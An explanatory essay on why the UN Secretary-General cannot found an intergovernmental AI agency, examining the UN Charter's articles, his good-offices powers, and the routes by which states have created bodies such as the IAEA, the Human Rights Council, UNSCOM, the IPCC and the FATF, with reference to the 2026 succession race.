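# Why the UN Secretary-General cannot create a global AI agency, and who can

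## What is an intergovernmental body, and why do people want one for AI?

At a press briefing on 12 June 2023, a reporter asked António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), whether the UN should bring world leaders together to discuss artificial intelligence (AI). Guterres replied that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to the UN's transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. The IAEA promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and watches for breaches of the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Guterres liked its thorough knowledge of its subject and its regulatory functions, "even if limited". When a reporter asked him to describe the AI agency, he began by saying that "only Member States can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations".

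At the same briefing, he said he would himself appoint a scientific advisory board within days and create a high-level advisory body on AI after a summit in September. The agency was different because it would be an intergovernmental body, a standing body whose members are states, which speak and decide through their official representatives. The broadcaster Voice of America headlined its report *UN Chief Considering Watchdog Agency for AI*, as if the choice were his, but the report itself explains that he had no authority to create one and that the decision lay with the UN's 193 member states.

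### Who does what in the United Nations

The UN is itself an intergovernmental body. It had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today. Its founding treaty, the United Nations Charter, divides the work among six principal organs, of which four matter here. (The other two are the International Court of Justice and the Trusteeship Council, which suspended its work in 1994.)

Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly may discuss anything within the scope of the UN Charter. It approves the UN's budget, decides how much each member pays, and can set up subsidiary organs, which work under it and need no new treaty. It has real power over the UN's internal affairs, but it can mostly only make recommendations about what member states do.

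The Security Council is smaller than the General Assembly and has more power. Five of its 15 members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the Assembly elects the other ten to two-year terms. Every UN member has agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, which can include sanctions and the use of force. But the Council is responsible for peace and security, so it can do little about a question on AI unless the question affects them.

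The Economic and Social Council has 54 members, which the Assembly elects for three-year terms. It commissions studies, makes recommendations and can draft treaties for the Assembly to consider. It also coordinates the work of the specialized agencies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). States founded each of these agencies by a separate agreement, and each has its own leadership and budget, so they are not departments of the UN. Two of them, the International Labour Organization and the Universal Postal Union, are older than the UN, according to the United Nations' *UN Family of Organizations*. The IAEA differs slightly from these agencies in that it reports to the Security Council and the General Assembly, according to notes to a chart of the UN system from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

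The Secretariat consists of the Secretary-General and, according to the United Nations' *Main Bodies*, tens of thousands of staff, who carry out the work that the other UN organs give them. No states are members of it. The Charter describes the Secretary-General as the organization's "chief administrative officer", although his fame and his role as its public voice can make him seem like its president.

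### Experts, staff and states

News reports tend to use "UN body" for at least three kinds of institution, and treating them as one causes a lot of confusion about AI governance.

A panel of experts is a group of people chosen for their knowledge. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which Guterres formed in October 2023, was such a panel. Its members served in a personal capacity, and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), includes a notice that no member need endorse every point in it. This freedom lets experts report findings that their own governments would rather not read, but it also means that their signatures don't commit those governments to anything.

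An office of UN staff works continuously, preparing meetings, writing papers, and keeping other parts of the UN system in touch with one another. The Advisory Body proposed a small AI office within the Secretariat, close to the Secretary-General, to act as "glue" between the Body's other proposals. Staff of such an office may not take instructions from any government and have no power to instruct one.

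The IAEA's members, by contrast, are states. It had 176 of them in June 2023, according to Inquirer Business' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023), so a body of this kind can have wide authority without including every country. Each delegate speaks on instructions from her government and votes on its behalf. This is slow and lets politics into technical questions. But it is the only one of these arrangements in which governments take on obligations towards one another, and an agency needs those obligations to inspect or restrict anything.

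### Resolutions, treaties and ways of deciding

States that want to act together through the UN generally do so by resolution or by treaty.

A resolution is a text that an organ such as the General Assembly adopts. Only member states or the Assembly's president can formally submit a draft, though the Secretariat may help with the wording if they ask. An adopted Assembly resolution is addressed to all 193 members, including those that opposed it, but its requests to members are recommendations with no legal force. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains that only Security Council resolutions can be legally binding on members.

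A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The United Nations Treaty Collection takes this definition from the 1969 Vienna Convention and notes that an agreement can be a treaty whether it is called a "charter", a "statute" or a "convention". A treaty binds only the states that join it. Supporters of an AI agency therefore have to choose between a resolution, which is addressed to all states but does not bind them, and a treaty, which binds its parties but may not include the countries supporters most want to reach.

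The rules for reaching a decision matter as much as its legal form. In the General Assembly, ordinary questions need a simple majority, and important ones, including the budget and recommendations on peace and security, need two thirds. Abstentions do not count as votes. If 60 states vote for a resolution, 50 vote against, and the remaining 83 abstain or stay away, an ordinary resolution passes with the support of fewer than a third of the members. An important one fails, because it would need 74 of the 110 votes.

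Unanimity is the opposite extreme: every member has to agree, so any member can stop the decision.

Consensus means that members adopt a text without a vote because none of them formally objects. It is weaker than unanimity, since a government with serious reservations may stay silent and explain its misgivings afterwards. About 80 per cent of Assembly resolutions pass this way. A single objection breaks a consensus, and the United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide to Assembly procedure, describes how delegations use that power to extract concessions. In the Assembly, the majority can call a vote and win it, so a delegation that holds out too long may lose the concessions it had already gained. In a forum whose rules or habits exclude voting, a lone objector effectively has a veto.

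A veto in the strict sense belongs to particular members. Most Security Council decisions need nine votes out of 15, and any of the five permanent members can defeat them by voting against. The choice of Guterres's successor is an example. The Council has to recommend a candidate to the Assembly before his term ends on 31 December 2026, and it takes secret straw polls to gauge support. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that in the tenth poll, on 30 November, the UN trade chief Rebeca Grynspan had 11 votes in favour and four against. Two of the four came from permanent members, who could veto her in a formal vote even though she had more than nine votes. Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, had seven in favour and eight against, so he would have fallen short even without a veto.

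### The case for a global AI body

Much of the argument for an intergovernmental AI body appears in the Advisory Body's report, and it starts from the fact that AI crosses borders. Companies gather the minerals and training data for AI from all over the world, then offer the finished systems internationally. When a system causes harm, the developer, the operator and the people affected may be in different countries, with no single authority able to trace the whole incident.

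The development of AI also concentrates power and wealth. The leading developers work in a few countries, whose governments can write laws for them and send officials to their offices. Other countries are affected too, but a government that hosts no major developer has little to bargain with on its own. One attraction of an international body is that it would give such a government a seat.

Another reason is competition between states. Two governments may both want strict safety rules, but each may fear that strict rules at home would drive developers abroad or let the other country get ahead. Each then has a reason to relax its standards, whatever the other does, and both may end up with weaker rules than either wanted. The Advisory Body warned of such a "race to the bottom" on safety and rights. An agreement could prevent it if each side can tell whether the other is complying, which is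 why discussions of common rules quickly turn to inspection.

The Advisory Body called the need for global governance "irrefutable", which is stronger than its argument supports. Harm that crosses borders is a good reason for states to coordinate, but it does not by itself justify a new agency, let alone one that includes every country. The worry about competition, taken alone, supports an agreement among the few states where the leading developers work. The case for including other states must depend on fairness to the people affected and on the Advisory Body's further prediction that no state or group of states will be able to control the technology as it spreads. Both are serious considerations, but a government can accept the danger of a race and still prefer to address it within a small group of states.

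People who want a global body disagree about what it should do. A modest version would report regularly on what AI systems can do, what the risks are and where researchers disagree. It might also keep a register of technical standards, or give governments a place to tell one another about serious incidents. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested something more ambitious in May 2023. According to Inquirer Business, it said a body like the IAEA could restrict the deployment of AI systems, vet their compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power. A state would lose almost nothing by joining the modest version, but to join the ambitious one it would have to let outsiders examine some of the most valuable and secret work in its economy.

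Guterres's own statements cover most of this range. On 18 July 2023 he addressed the Security Council's first debate on AI, which the United Kingdom had convened. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named three possible models: the IAEA, ICAO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC assesses published research on the climate and does not regulate. Its members are governments, though scientists write its reports. ICAO sets common standards for civil aviation, which national authorities then apply to their own airlines and airports. The IAEA sends inspectors to check what states declare about their nuclear material. In June he had singled out the IAEA, partly for its regulatory functions, but five weeks later his possible models for an AI agency ranged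 from a scientific review body to an inspectorate.

The duties he listed were correspondingly broad. The entity would help countries gain from AI and reduce its risks, offer expertise to governments that lacked it, and "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". "Internationally-agreed" means that states would decide on the mechanisms. In the speech, he claimed a mandate only to bring people together, which he drew from the Charter's concern for future generations.

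The same speech contains the best reasons to doubt the nuclear comparison. Guterres told the Council that powerful AI models were already widely available to the public, that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world leaving very little trace, and that private companies lead in AI to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. IAEA inspectors can weigh nuclear material and visit the sites that hold it, whereas a trained AI model is a file that people can copy. OpenAI's idea of tracking computing power addresses part of this problem, because the chips that train the largest models are physical objects in large buildings, but it does little about models already in circulation.

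Guterres has kept asking for the stronger functions. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the UN's scientific panel on AI gives all countries the same evidence, and that its yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, gives each of them a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted states to use both to build common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify the risks.

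## What can the Secretary-General create without asking the member states?

The Secretary-General can appoint people to advise, mediate or investigate, often on his own initiative, but he cannot found a body whose members are states. This follows from the powers the UN Charter gives to his office and to others, though no single sentence of the Charter states it. Guterres was therefore right about the law in June 2023, when he told reporters that he would appoint an advisory body on AI himself but that only member states could create an AI agency.

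### The Charter, article by article

Article 7 of the United Nations Charter lists the Secretariat as one of six principal organs, alongside the General Assembly and the Security Council. It adds that subsidiary organs "may be established in accordance with the present Charter", without specifying who may establish them. Later articles give that power to other principal organs. Under Article 22 the General Assembly may establish the subsidiary organs it needs, under Article 29 the Security Council may do the same, and under Article 68 the Economic and Social Council sets up commissions. Articles 97 to 101, which cover the Secretariat, contain no similar provision.

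Article 97 makes the Secretary-General the UN's chief administrative officer. That role readily implies a power to consult experts, because an administrator needs advice. But an administrator runs an existing organization, so the role is a much weaker basis for a power to enrol governments in something new.

Article 98 seems to give the Secretary-General more room. Besides acting as secretary to the meetings of four other UN organs and reporting to the General Assembly every year, he performs "such other functions as are entrusted to him by these organs". The article does not list these functions, so they could be almost anything, but another organ must assign them, and it can presumably delegate only powers it has. The Assembly mostly makes recommendations to states, so it cannot give him the power to bind them. The Security Council can bind states and could in principle give him stronger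 powers, though only on questions of peace and security.

Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring to the Security Council's attention any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace. He needs nobody's permission, but the Council decides how to respond. Guterres invoked the article over the war in Gaza on 6 December 2023 and appealed for a ceasefire. Two days later the United States vetoed a draft resolution that demanded one. He could also use Article 99 if he judged that advanced AI threatened peace, but any permanent member could veto the Council's response.

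Article 100 protects the Secretary-General's independence. He and his staff may not seek or accept instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. This also means he cannot create an intergovernmental AI agency by hiring staff. Even if he hired people from all 193 member states, they could not represent their governments because they could not take instructions from them.

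The Secretary-General does not fully control hiring either. Under Article 101, he appoints staff according to regulations the Assembly sets, and under Article 17, the Assembly controls the budget. An office that needs permanent posts and regular funding therefore needs the Assembly's agreement, even if it consists only of UN officials.

Some lesser-known articles of the Charter also give the Secretary-General little power to act alone. He can call a special session of the Assembly only when the Security Council or a majority of members request it. He cannot ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion on a disagreement with members about his powers unless the Assembly has authorized the Secretariat to request one. Article 59 is the most relevant to an AI agency, since it deals with starting negotiations "among the states concerned" to create new specialized agencies. Article 60 makes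 the Assembly responsible for that work, with the Economic and Social Council under its authority, and neither article mentions the Secretary-General.

The Charter provides for the creation of new bodies in several places, and each time it gives the power to an organ made up of states. The absence of such a power from Chapter XV would not be enough to show that the Secretary-General lacks it, since no article mentions special envoys either, and Secretaries-General regularly appoint them. But even if the Charter had never mentioned subsidiary organs, the Secretary-General could not make states members of a new agency. Appointing an envoy requires only that person's acceptance, while a state's membership requires the agreement of its government, which no UN official can give on its behalf.

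### What he can do on his own

Much of a Secretary-General's independent work is called good offices, which means using the standing of his position to get the parties to a dispute talking. According to the United Nations' account of his mediation role, he can start this work on his own initiative or at the request of a party, the Security Council or the General Assembly.

When the Secretary-General acts without asking the member states, he usually appoints an envoy. Global Observatory's *On UN Good Offices, the Less the Council Agrees* (2026) gives two recent examples. In November 2023 Guterres appointed a personal envoy for Sudan, and the Security Council welcomed the appointment ten days later. In March 2026 he sent Jean Arnault as his personal envoy for the conflict in the Middle East. When the Council's members cannot agree on a mission, an envoy may be the only UN presence in a conflict.

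He can also invite governments, companies and scientists to a meeting, publish a report, or submit a proposal to the member states. Writing the first proposal gives him some influence over the debate that follows. The UN's Advisory Body on AI began as such a proposal.

### The Advisory Body and the technology office

In 2020 Guterres sent the Assembly a report, the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence traces its origin to a proposal in that report. Guterres acted on the proposal on 26 October 2023, when he announced a body of 39 members, including technology executives, government officials and academics, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Creates Advisory Body to Address AI Governance* (2023) reported.

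The Advisory Body's terms of reference, printed at the end of its final report, describe 38 members and a member secretary. Governments and anyone who answered a public call could nominate candidates, but the Secretary-General selected the members and was to balance them by gender, age, region and expertise. He chose Omar Sultan Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, among others. All members served in a personal capacity, so Al Olama's appointment did not make his country a member.

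The Body was to work for one year, which the Secretary-General could extend, and to deliver its first report by the end of 2023. A second report, due by 31 August 2024, could include detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency for AI. Guterres could therefore commission a design for an agency that he had no power to create. The Body's members did not recommend an agency for the time being, and added that any decision to begin a formal process would "naturally" lie with member states.

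None of this needed a vote, because the Body had no states as members and its reports bound nobody. Its terms of reference required it to respect existing UN structures and the prerogatives of national governments. Donors funded it outside the regular budget, which the Assembly controls, and its small secretariat worked from the existing office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology. The Body was an unusually prominent panel of advisers to an administrator, and Article 97 is enough to support that.

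Paying for the work with donations made it quick to start, but it bypassed the Assembly's budget approval, when every member state can ask what the money is for. It also made the work depend on donors who can stop giving. This arrangement is tolerable for a panel with a year's work to do, but it would be a poor one for an inspectorate, whose donors might include the governments or companies under inspection.

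The technology envoy's office shows the limits of what the Secretary-General can create on his own. He could appoint an envoy, as he could for Sudan, and provide a small staff, but a lasting office needed the General Assembly's approval. In the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on digital policy, member states asked him to submit a proposal to the Assembly for a new office built on the envoy's, detailing its functions, staffing and resources. The Assembly approved the plan that December, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opened in January 2025.

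The Advisory Body seems to have had this constraint in mind when it proposed its small AI office in the Secretariat. It suggested that the office draw first on existing UN resources and borrow some staff from the specialized agencies, which would reduce the new money needed from the Assembly.

### The argument that the office has wider powers

A supporter of a strong Secretary-General could accept all this and still argue that the 1945 text is a poor guide to the office today. Dag Hammarskjöld, the second Secretary-General, made the classic version of this argument while the Soviet Union was attacking him for alleged bias over the crisis in the Congo. In *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, a lecture at Oxford, Hammarskjöld (1961) compared his position with that of his predecessors at the League of Nations. The League's first Secretary-General never addressed its Assembly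 and spoke in its Council much as a committee secretary would.

Hammarskjöld thought the Charter had changed this. Article 98 let the Assembly and the Security Council give the Secretary-General political decisions to carry out, even where that drew him into conflicts between states. Article 99 went further by giving him a political responsibility of his own. Hammarskjöld cited legal scholars who held that the right to warn the Council carries, "by necessary implication", a broad discretion to make inquiries and engage in informal diplomacy. This is good reasoning, since nobody can judge whether a situation threatens peace without first finding out about it.

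The International Court of Justice had already accepted a similar principle for the UN as a whole in a 1949 advisory opinion. It held that the organization has the powers it needs to perform its duties, even where the Charter does not mention them. Lawyers call these implied powers.

Secretaries-General have also widened their role through practice. Hammarskjöld and his predecessor, Trygve Lie, had to struggle for the freedom to investigate and mediate, but member states soon accepted it as a central part of the job, according to PassBlue (2012). Global Observatory reports that in September 1980, the day after Iraq invaded Iran, Kurt Waldheim told the Security Council that he had already appealed to both sides to stop fighting and offered his good offices. The Council then passed a resolution supporting his efforts, and in November he appointed Olof Palme, a former prime minister of Sweden,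 as his representative. During the Falklands war of 1982, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar negotiated with Britain and Argentina over a ceasefire and withdrawal. The Council had given him no role, but it endorsed his work afterwards.

For AI, the lesson would be to start work first and get the mandate later. Without the member states' permission, a Secretary-General could name an envoy for advanced AI, hold private talks with the governments that host the leading developers, have his staff prepare a draft agreement, and offer the UN as a place to negotiate it. I take this part of the argument seriously because people who stress the limits on what he can decide tend to overlook how much he can start.

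But this does not allow him to create an agency. Waldheim and Pérez de Cuéllar sent messages and people to governments that were free to refuse them. Palme could mediate between Iran and Iraq because both accepted him. The Falklands talks made some progress but did not stop the war. Chesterman (2006), in *Resolving the Contradictions of the Office*, observed that the role of mediator and fact-finder had become more useful, but that the members' political decisions still constrained it. After eight decades of practice, the Secretary-General has more room for diplomacy and inquiry but still cannot bind a state or make it join an organization.

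The doctrine of implied powers has the same limit. An implied power has to follow from a duty. The Secretary-General's duty to warn the Security Council implies a power to gather information, but not a power to set up a standing organization of governments with inspectors and a budget, because he can give a warning without one. The Court's opinion supports implied powers for the UN, but the Secretary-General does not necessarily hold all of them. Where the Charter already assigns the creation of new bodies to other organs, there is no reason to imply that power for him.

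Even the Secretary-General's power of inquiry is limited. *Keeping Watch for Peace*, a study of UN fact-finding, argues that he must not even appear to be deliberately hiding how he gathers information. He therefore depends largely on public evidence and what others choose to show him. This is a serious handicap with advanced AI, because private companies hold much of the important evidence.

### Powers on loan

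Member states can give the Secretary-General powers he otherwise lacks, even on matters as sensitive as chemical weapons. In 1987 the General Assembly asked him to investigate any member state's report of the possible use of chemical or biological weapons and to send his findings to all members. The Security Council backed the arrangement the following year. He has no permanent inspectorate for this work, so when a case comes up he calls on experts and laboratories that governments have nominated in advance.

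The best-known case is Syria, whose own government asked for an investigation in 2013. After months of negotiation over access, a UN team reached Damascus that August. It found clear and convincing evidence that rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin had struck the suburbs of Ghouta on 21 August. The team's task did not include identifying who had fired them.

An Assembly resolution could create a similar arrangement for serious AI incidents, without a treaty or a new organization. A government that distrusted its neighbour's account of an incident could then ask the Secretary-General to investigate. But the Secretary-General's experts entered Syria with its government's consent, and an Assembly resolution on AI would not oblige a government to open a company's laboratory to them.

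Member states can also lend the Secretary-General much more authority. When Britain and France went to war with Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956, their vetoes kept the Security Council from acting. The General Assembly, where they had no veto, gave Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld the authority to reopen the canal, as Global Observatory recounts. He put a retired American general, Raymond Wheeler, in charge of a hired salvage fleet, which finished clearing the canal the following April.

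The Security Council can give an envoy a mandate through an exchange of letters with the Secretary-General, as it did in 1999 for Kofi Annan's envoy to the peace process in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. This spares the Council from drafting and voting on a resolution, which any permanent member can obstruct. Such an exchange works well for an envoy, but it would not make any state a member of an AI agency.

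### Changing the Charter

Member states could amend the Charter to let a Secretary-General found such an agency. Under Article 108, two thirds of all the Assembly's members, currently 129 states, must adopt the amendment. Because the count includes members that don't vote, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Two thirds of the members must then ratify the amendment through their own constitutional procedures, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Article 109 also allows a general conference to review the Charter, but its proposals need the same ratifications.

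Amendments to the UN Charter are rare. Those that the United Nations lists came into force in 1965, 1968 and 1973, between 20 and 30 months after adoption. They enlarged the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council and adjusted the voting rules to match, but none changed the Secretary-General's powers.

Amending the Charter would be a strange route to an AI agency, because all five permanent members would have to approve a new power for an official they do not control. If they were willing to do that, they would probably be willing to negotiate an agency directly, which states can do without an amendment.

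### Dependence on the permanent members

The permanent members also have leverage over the Secretary-General. Under Article 97, a candidate needs the Security Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can veto, for a second term as well as a first. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, who held the office in the 1990s, lost his chance of a second term after clashing with Washington over Bosnia, according to Global Observatory. Hammarskjöld had earlier faced a Soviet campaign to dismantle his office.

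The choice of Guterres's successor shows how strong this hold is. The Assembly and the Security Council opened the process with a joint letter on 25 November 2025. Every candidate needs a nomination from at least one member state, though not necessarily their own, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. Tonga, for instance, nominated Ivonne A-Baki, a former minister from Ecuador. Candidates publish a vision statement and answer questions in webcast sessions. The decision then passes to private straw polls in the Security Council, whose members mark each candidate "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion expressed".

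The Council held its first poll on 30 July 2026, and the results have leaked since then. Rebeca Grynspan, the UN trade chief, received ten votes in favour in that poll, seven in August and nine in September, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 3rd straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). She reached 12 on 5 November. In the ninth poll, on 20 November, she was back to ten, and each of the eight candidates reportedly faced opposition from at least two permanent members, according to Arete News' *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes* (2026).

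The tenth poll, on 30 November, was also inconclusive. Grynspan still led, but two permanent members opposed her. The main change was in the vote for Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates who had entered the race late. According to ABC News, she had eight votes in favour and five against, and the number of permanent members opposing her had fallen from three to one. She was still one vote short of the nine she needed, and a single permanent member could veto her.

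All this gives anyone who wants the job a reason to be careful about AI. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers work, are both permanent members, and a candidate who promised to press an inspectorate on them would take a considerable risk. It is hard to tell how much this affects what candidates do, because the polls are secret and governments don't have to explain their votes. It is also at most part of the explanation. Guterres is in his last weeks and has no further term to lose, but he still has to ask member states for an AI framework because he has no power to create one himself.

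By 4 December there was still no successor. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, said all 15 members of the Council wanted a decision before the end of the year but that they might have to make "contingency plans", ABC News reported. The Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council cannot agree. Massoud (2026) had pointed out this gap in October in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* Some diplomats think an under-secretary-general could serve as a caretaker while the Council looks for new candidates. In November Guterres gave member states a year to develop a framework for AI risks, and nearly all of that year will fall under his successor or a caretaker.

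## How do new intergovernmental bodies come into existence?

Neither Guterres nor the next Secretary-General can found an AI agency, so the framework Guterres asked for in November depends on governments. They have five main ways to create a body in which they are the members and make the decisions. The faster ways mostly produce bodies that cannot compel a state to act against its will. The exception is the Security Council, which can act within weeks and bind every UN member unless a permanent member uses its veto.

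| Route | Who decides, and by what vote | What the body can do | A real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary organ of the General Assembly (Article 22) | All 193 member states, by simple majority, or by two thirds on important questions | Debate, study, review and recommend | Human Rights Council: proposal in March 2005, vote in March 2006 |
| Subsidiary organ of the Security Council (Article 29) | 15 members; nine votes and, for binding powers, no veto | Carry out decisions that bind all UN members, on peace and security only | Special Commission on Iraq's weapons: vote in April 1991, first inspection in June |
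| Treaty organization, which may become a specialized agency (Articles 57, 59 and 63) | Each state for itself, by ratifying; the treaty fixes how many must do so | Whatever its members accept in the treaty, including inspection | IAEA: proposal in December 1953, statute in force in July 1957 |
| Joint decision of existing agencies | The agencies' governing bodies, under their own rules | Work within the parent agencies' mandates | IPCC: first discussions in mid-1987, first session in November 1988 |
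| Informal club | The founding governments, by agreement among themselves | Set standards, review members and put pressure on outsiders | Financial Action Task Force: founded in July 1989, first standards in April 1990 |

### A vote in the General Assembly

The General Assembly can create a subsidiary organ with one resolution, which no parliament has to ratify, and the UN can supply staff and meeting rooms. The Human Rights Council is the best-known recent example, and it is the closest precedent for what Guterres has been attempting because it also began with a Secretary-General's proposal.

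By 2005 the UN's Commission on Human Rights, a body of 53 states under the Economic and Social Council, had a poor reputation. Governments with bad human rights records sought seats on it to protect themselves from criticism, and Libya had chaired its 2003 session. In December 2004 a panel advising Secretary-General Kofi Annan on UN reform recommended opening the Commission to every member state. In March 2005 Annan instead proposed replacing it with a smaller Human Rights Council, whose members the General Assembly would elect by a two-thirds majority. He soon added that its members should review one another's records.

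World leaders agreed at a summit that September to create the Human Rights Council, but they could not agree on its size, membership or powers. They left these to the Assembly's president, Jan Eliasson of Sweden, who spent the winter negotiating a text. The Assembly adopted it on 15 March 2006 by 170 votes to four, with three abstentions. The United States voted against it because it thought the rules were too weak to keep out abusive governments. It could not block the plan because its veto applies only in the Security Council. The new council first met that June.

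Annan's proposal gave governments a specific plan to debate rather than a general complaint, and he timed it for a summit that needed results. A Secretary-General could also more easily say that the Commission had lost its credibility than a government with a seat on it could. His idea of mutual review survived as the universal periodic review, in which UN members discuss each member's human rights record every few years.

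But the states set the terms. They cut the membership only from 53 to 47, and they replaced the two-thirds majority with a simple majority of all Assembly members, which made it easier for a government with a poor record to win a seat. Annan also had an advantage that anyone proposing an AI agency would lack, because he was asking states to replace a body that already had members, staff and a meeting place, so they knew roughly what they were voting for.

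The Human Rights Council can discuss any country and appoint investigators. In 2013 it set up an inquiry into North Korea, whose government refused to let the investigators in. They instead held public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington, interviewed people who had escaped, and published a highly critical report in 2014. The Council's periodic reviews of member states also depend on cooperation. Every member state took part in the first round, although no treaty requires them to, but in 2025 the United States did not take part in its own review.

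### Organs of the Security Council

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council used Article 29 of the UN Charter to set up a Special Commission to inspect Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Resolution 687, which provided for the commission, also required Iraq to accept the destruction of these weapons. The Council passed it on 3 April 1991 by 12 votes to one, with two abstentions. Iraq accepted it three days later, and the commission's first inspectors arrived in June.

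States negotiating a treaty could not have put inspectors in Iraq so quickly. But Iraq had just lost a war, and it still cooperated only grudgingly. In September 1991 Iraqi forces held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team would not hand back documents it had found. The commission's inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and never returned.

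The Council can also place duties on every state at once. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it voted unanimously to require all UN members to make the financing of terrorism a crime. The same resolution set up a committee of all 15 Council members to monitor compliance and gave governments 90 days to file their first reports.

So the Council could in principle create an AI inspectorate. But a permanent member that hosts leading AI developers would have to choose not to veto a resolution sending inspectors to its own companies. The Iraqi and counter-terrorism cases don't suggest that one would, because in both the permanent members were targeting others.

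A permanent member might not be able to veto a weaker Council organ. The Charter's veto does not apply to procedural questions, and Article 29 appears among the Council's rules of procedure. In September 1959 the Council set up a subcommittee to examine a complaint by Laos about North Vietnam. The Soviet Union voted against it, but the Council's president ruled that the decision was procedural and so had passed. The Soviet delegate called the ruling illegal. If the precedent still holds, nine members could set up a Council study group on AI over a permanent member's objection, but they could not give it power over any state that way.

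### A new treaty

A treaty organization can have whatever powers its members agree to give it. Governments negotiate and adopt a text, usually at a conference. They then sign it, which normally expresses an intention to join, and later ratify it, which means giving final consent under their own laws. The treaty takes effect when enough states have ratified it.

The IAEA went through all of these steps. On 8 December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the General Assembly that the nuclear powers hand over some of their uranium to an international agency for peaceful use. The Soviet Union at first refused to discuss the idea without a promise to renounce nuclear weapons. The United States began drafting with a small group of friendly states, and in early 1956 it brought the Soviet Union, India, Brazil and Czechoslovakia into a group of 12 that rewrote the draft in Washington.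 India objected that the agency would inspect poorer countries that needed its help but not the nuclear powers.

A conference of 81 states approved the statute unanimously in October 1956. It could take effect only when 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. This clause kept the agency from starting work without most of its key members. The statute came into force on 29 July 1957, more than three and a half years after the speech.

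Eisenhower could support his proposal in ways that no Secretary-General can support an AI agency. He had diplomats to draft the text and uranium to offer, and at the end of the 1956 conference he promised the new International Atomic Energy Agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235. If an AI agency were to offer its members something comparable, such as computing power, a government or a company would have to supply it.

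The inspectorate that people have in mind when they cite the IAEA as a model also took much longer to build. The agency's statute let inspectors check its own projects and any facilities that governments asked them to check, but it did not oblige members to open all their nuclear sites. The first inspection took place in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. A separate agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, was concluded in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the IAEA but have never joined that treaty, so inspectors can check only particular facilities there.

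A treaty organization does not have to belong to the UN system. If it has wide international responsibilities in economic, social or related fields, Article 57 of the Charter provides for a formal relationship with the UN. The Economic and Social Council negotiates the terms under Article 63, and the Assembly approves them. The organization then becomes a specialized agency. States signed the founding convention of ICAO, for example, in December 1944, before the UN existed. The convention took effect in April 1947, and ICAO became a specialized agency later that year.

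Besides starting negotiations under Article 59, the UN can turn one of its own organs into a specialized agency. The UN Industrial Development Organization began in 1966 as a subsidiary organ of the General Assembly. In 1979 states adopted a separate constitution for it, which needed the agreement of 80 states to take effect and didn't reach that number until 1985. States that want to convert an organ this way have to secure the required ratifications, just as they would for a new organization.

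### Existing agencies acting together

The World Meteorological Organization, a specialized agency, and the UN Environment Programme, a subsidiary organ of the General Assembly, created the IPCC without a treaty or a founding Assembly resolution. In mid-1987 their governing bodies took up the idea of an intergovernmental assessment of climate science and asked the heads of both institutions to work out the details. The panel held its first session in Geneva in November 1988, and the Assembly endorsed it a month later.

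International officials had a bigger part here than in the founding of the IAEA, since they designed much of the panel. But they did so on instructions from governments, given through the two institutions' governing bodies. Each institution also had to stay within its mandate, so the weather agency and the environment programme could commission climate assessments but could not limit any country's emissions. States dealt with emissions separately, starting with a climate treaty in 1992.

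Existing agencies can create a new body jointly, which suits tasks they could already do alone. This is quick because the agencies lend the new body their staff and legal standing, but the body then depends on them and on voluntary contributions to a common fund.

### Clubs without a treaty

A group of governments can also create a new body by announcing it, without any state ratifying a treaty. In July 1989 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met in Paris and set up the Financial Action Task Force to fight the laundering of drug money. They invited eight other countries to take part, and the European Commission brought the membership to 16. By April 1990 the group had published 40 recommendations on what governments and banks should do.

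The G20, a group of large rich and developing economies, created the Financial Stability Board in a similar way. In November 2008, during the financial crisis, its leaders called for an older forum of finance ministries, central banks and regulators to admit more members. At their London summit on 2 April 2009, they replaced that forum with the Board, which had a stronger mandate. The Board's charter creates no legal rights or obligations, but its members agree to apply common standards and review one another's progress.

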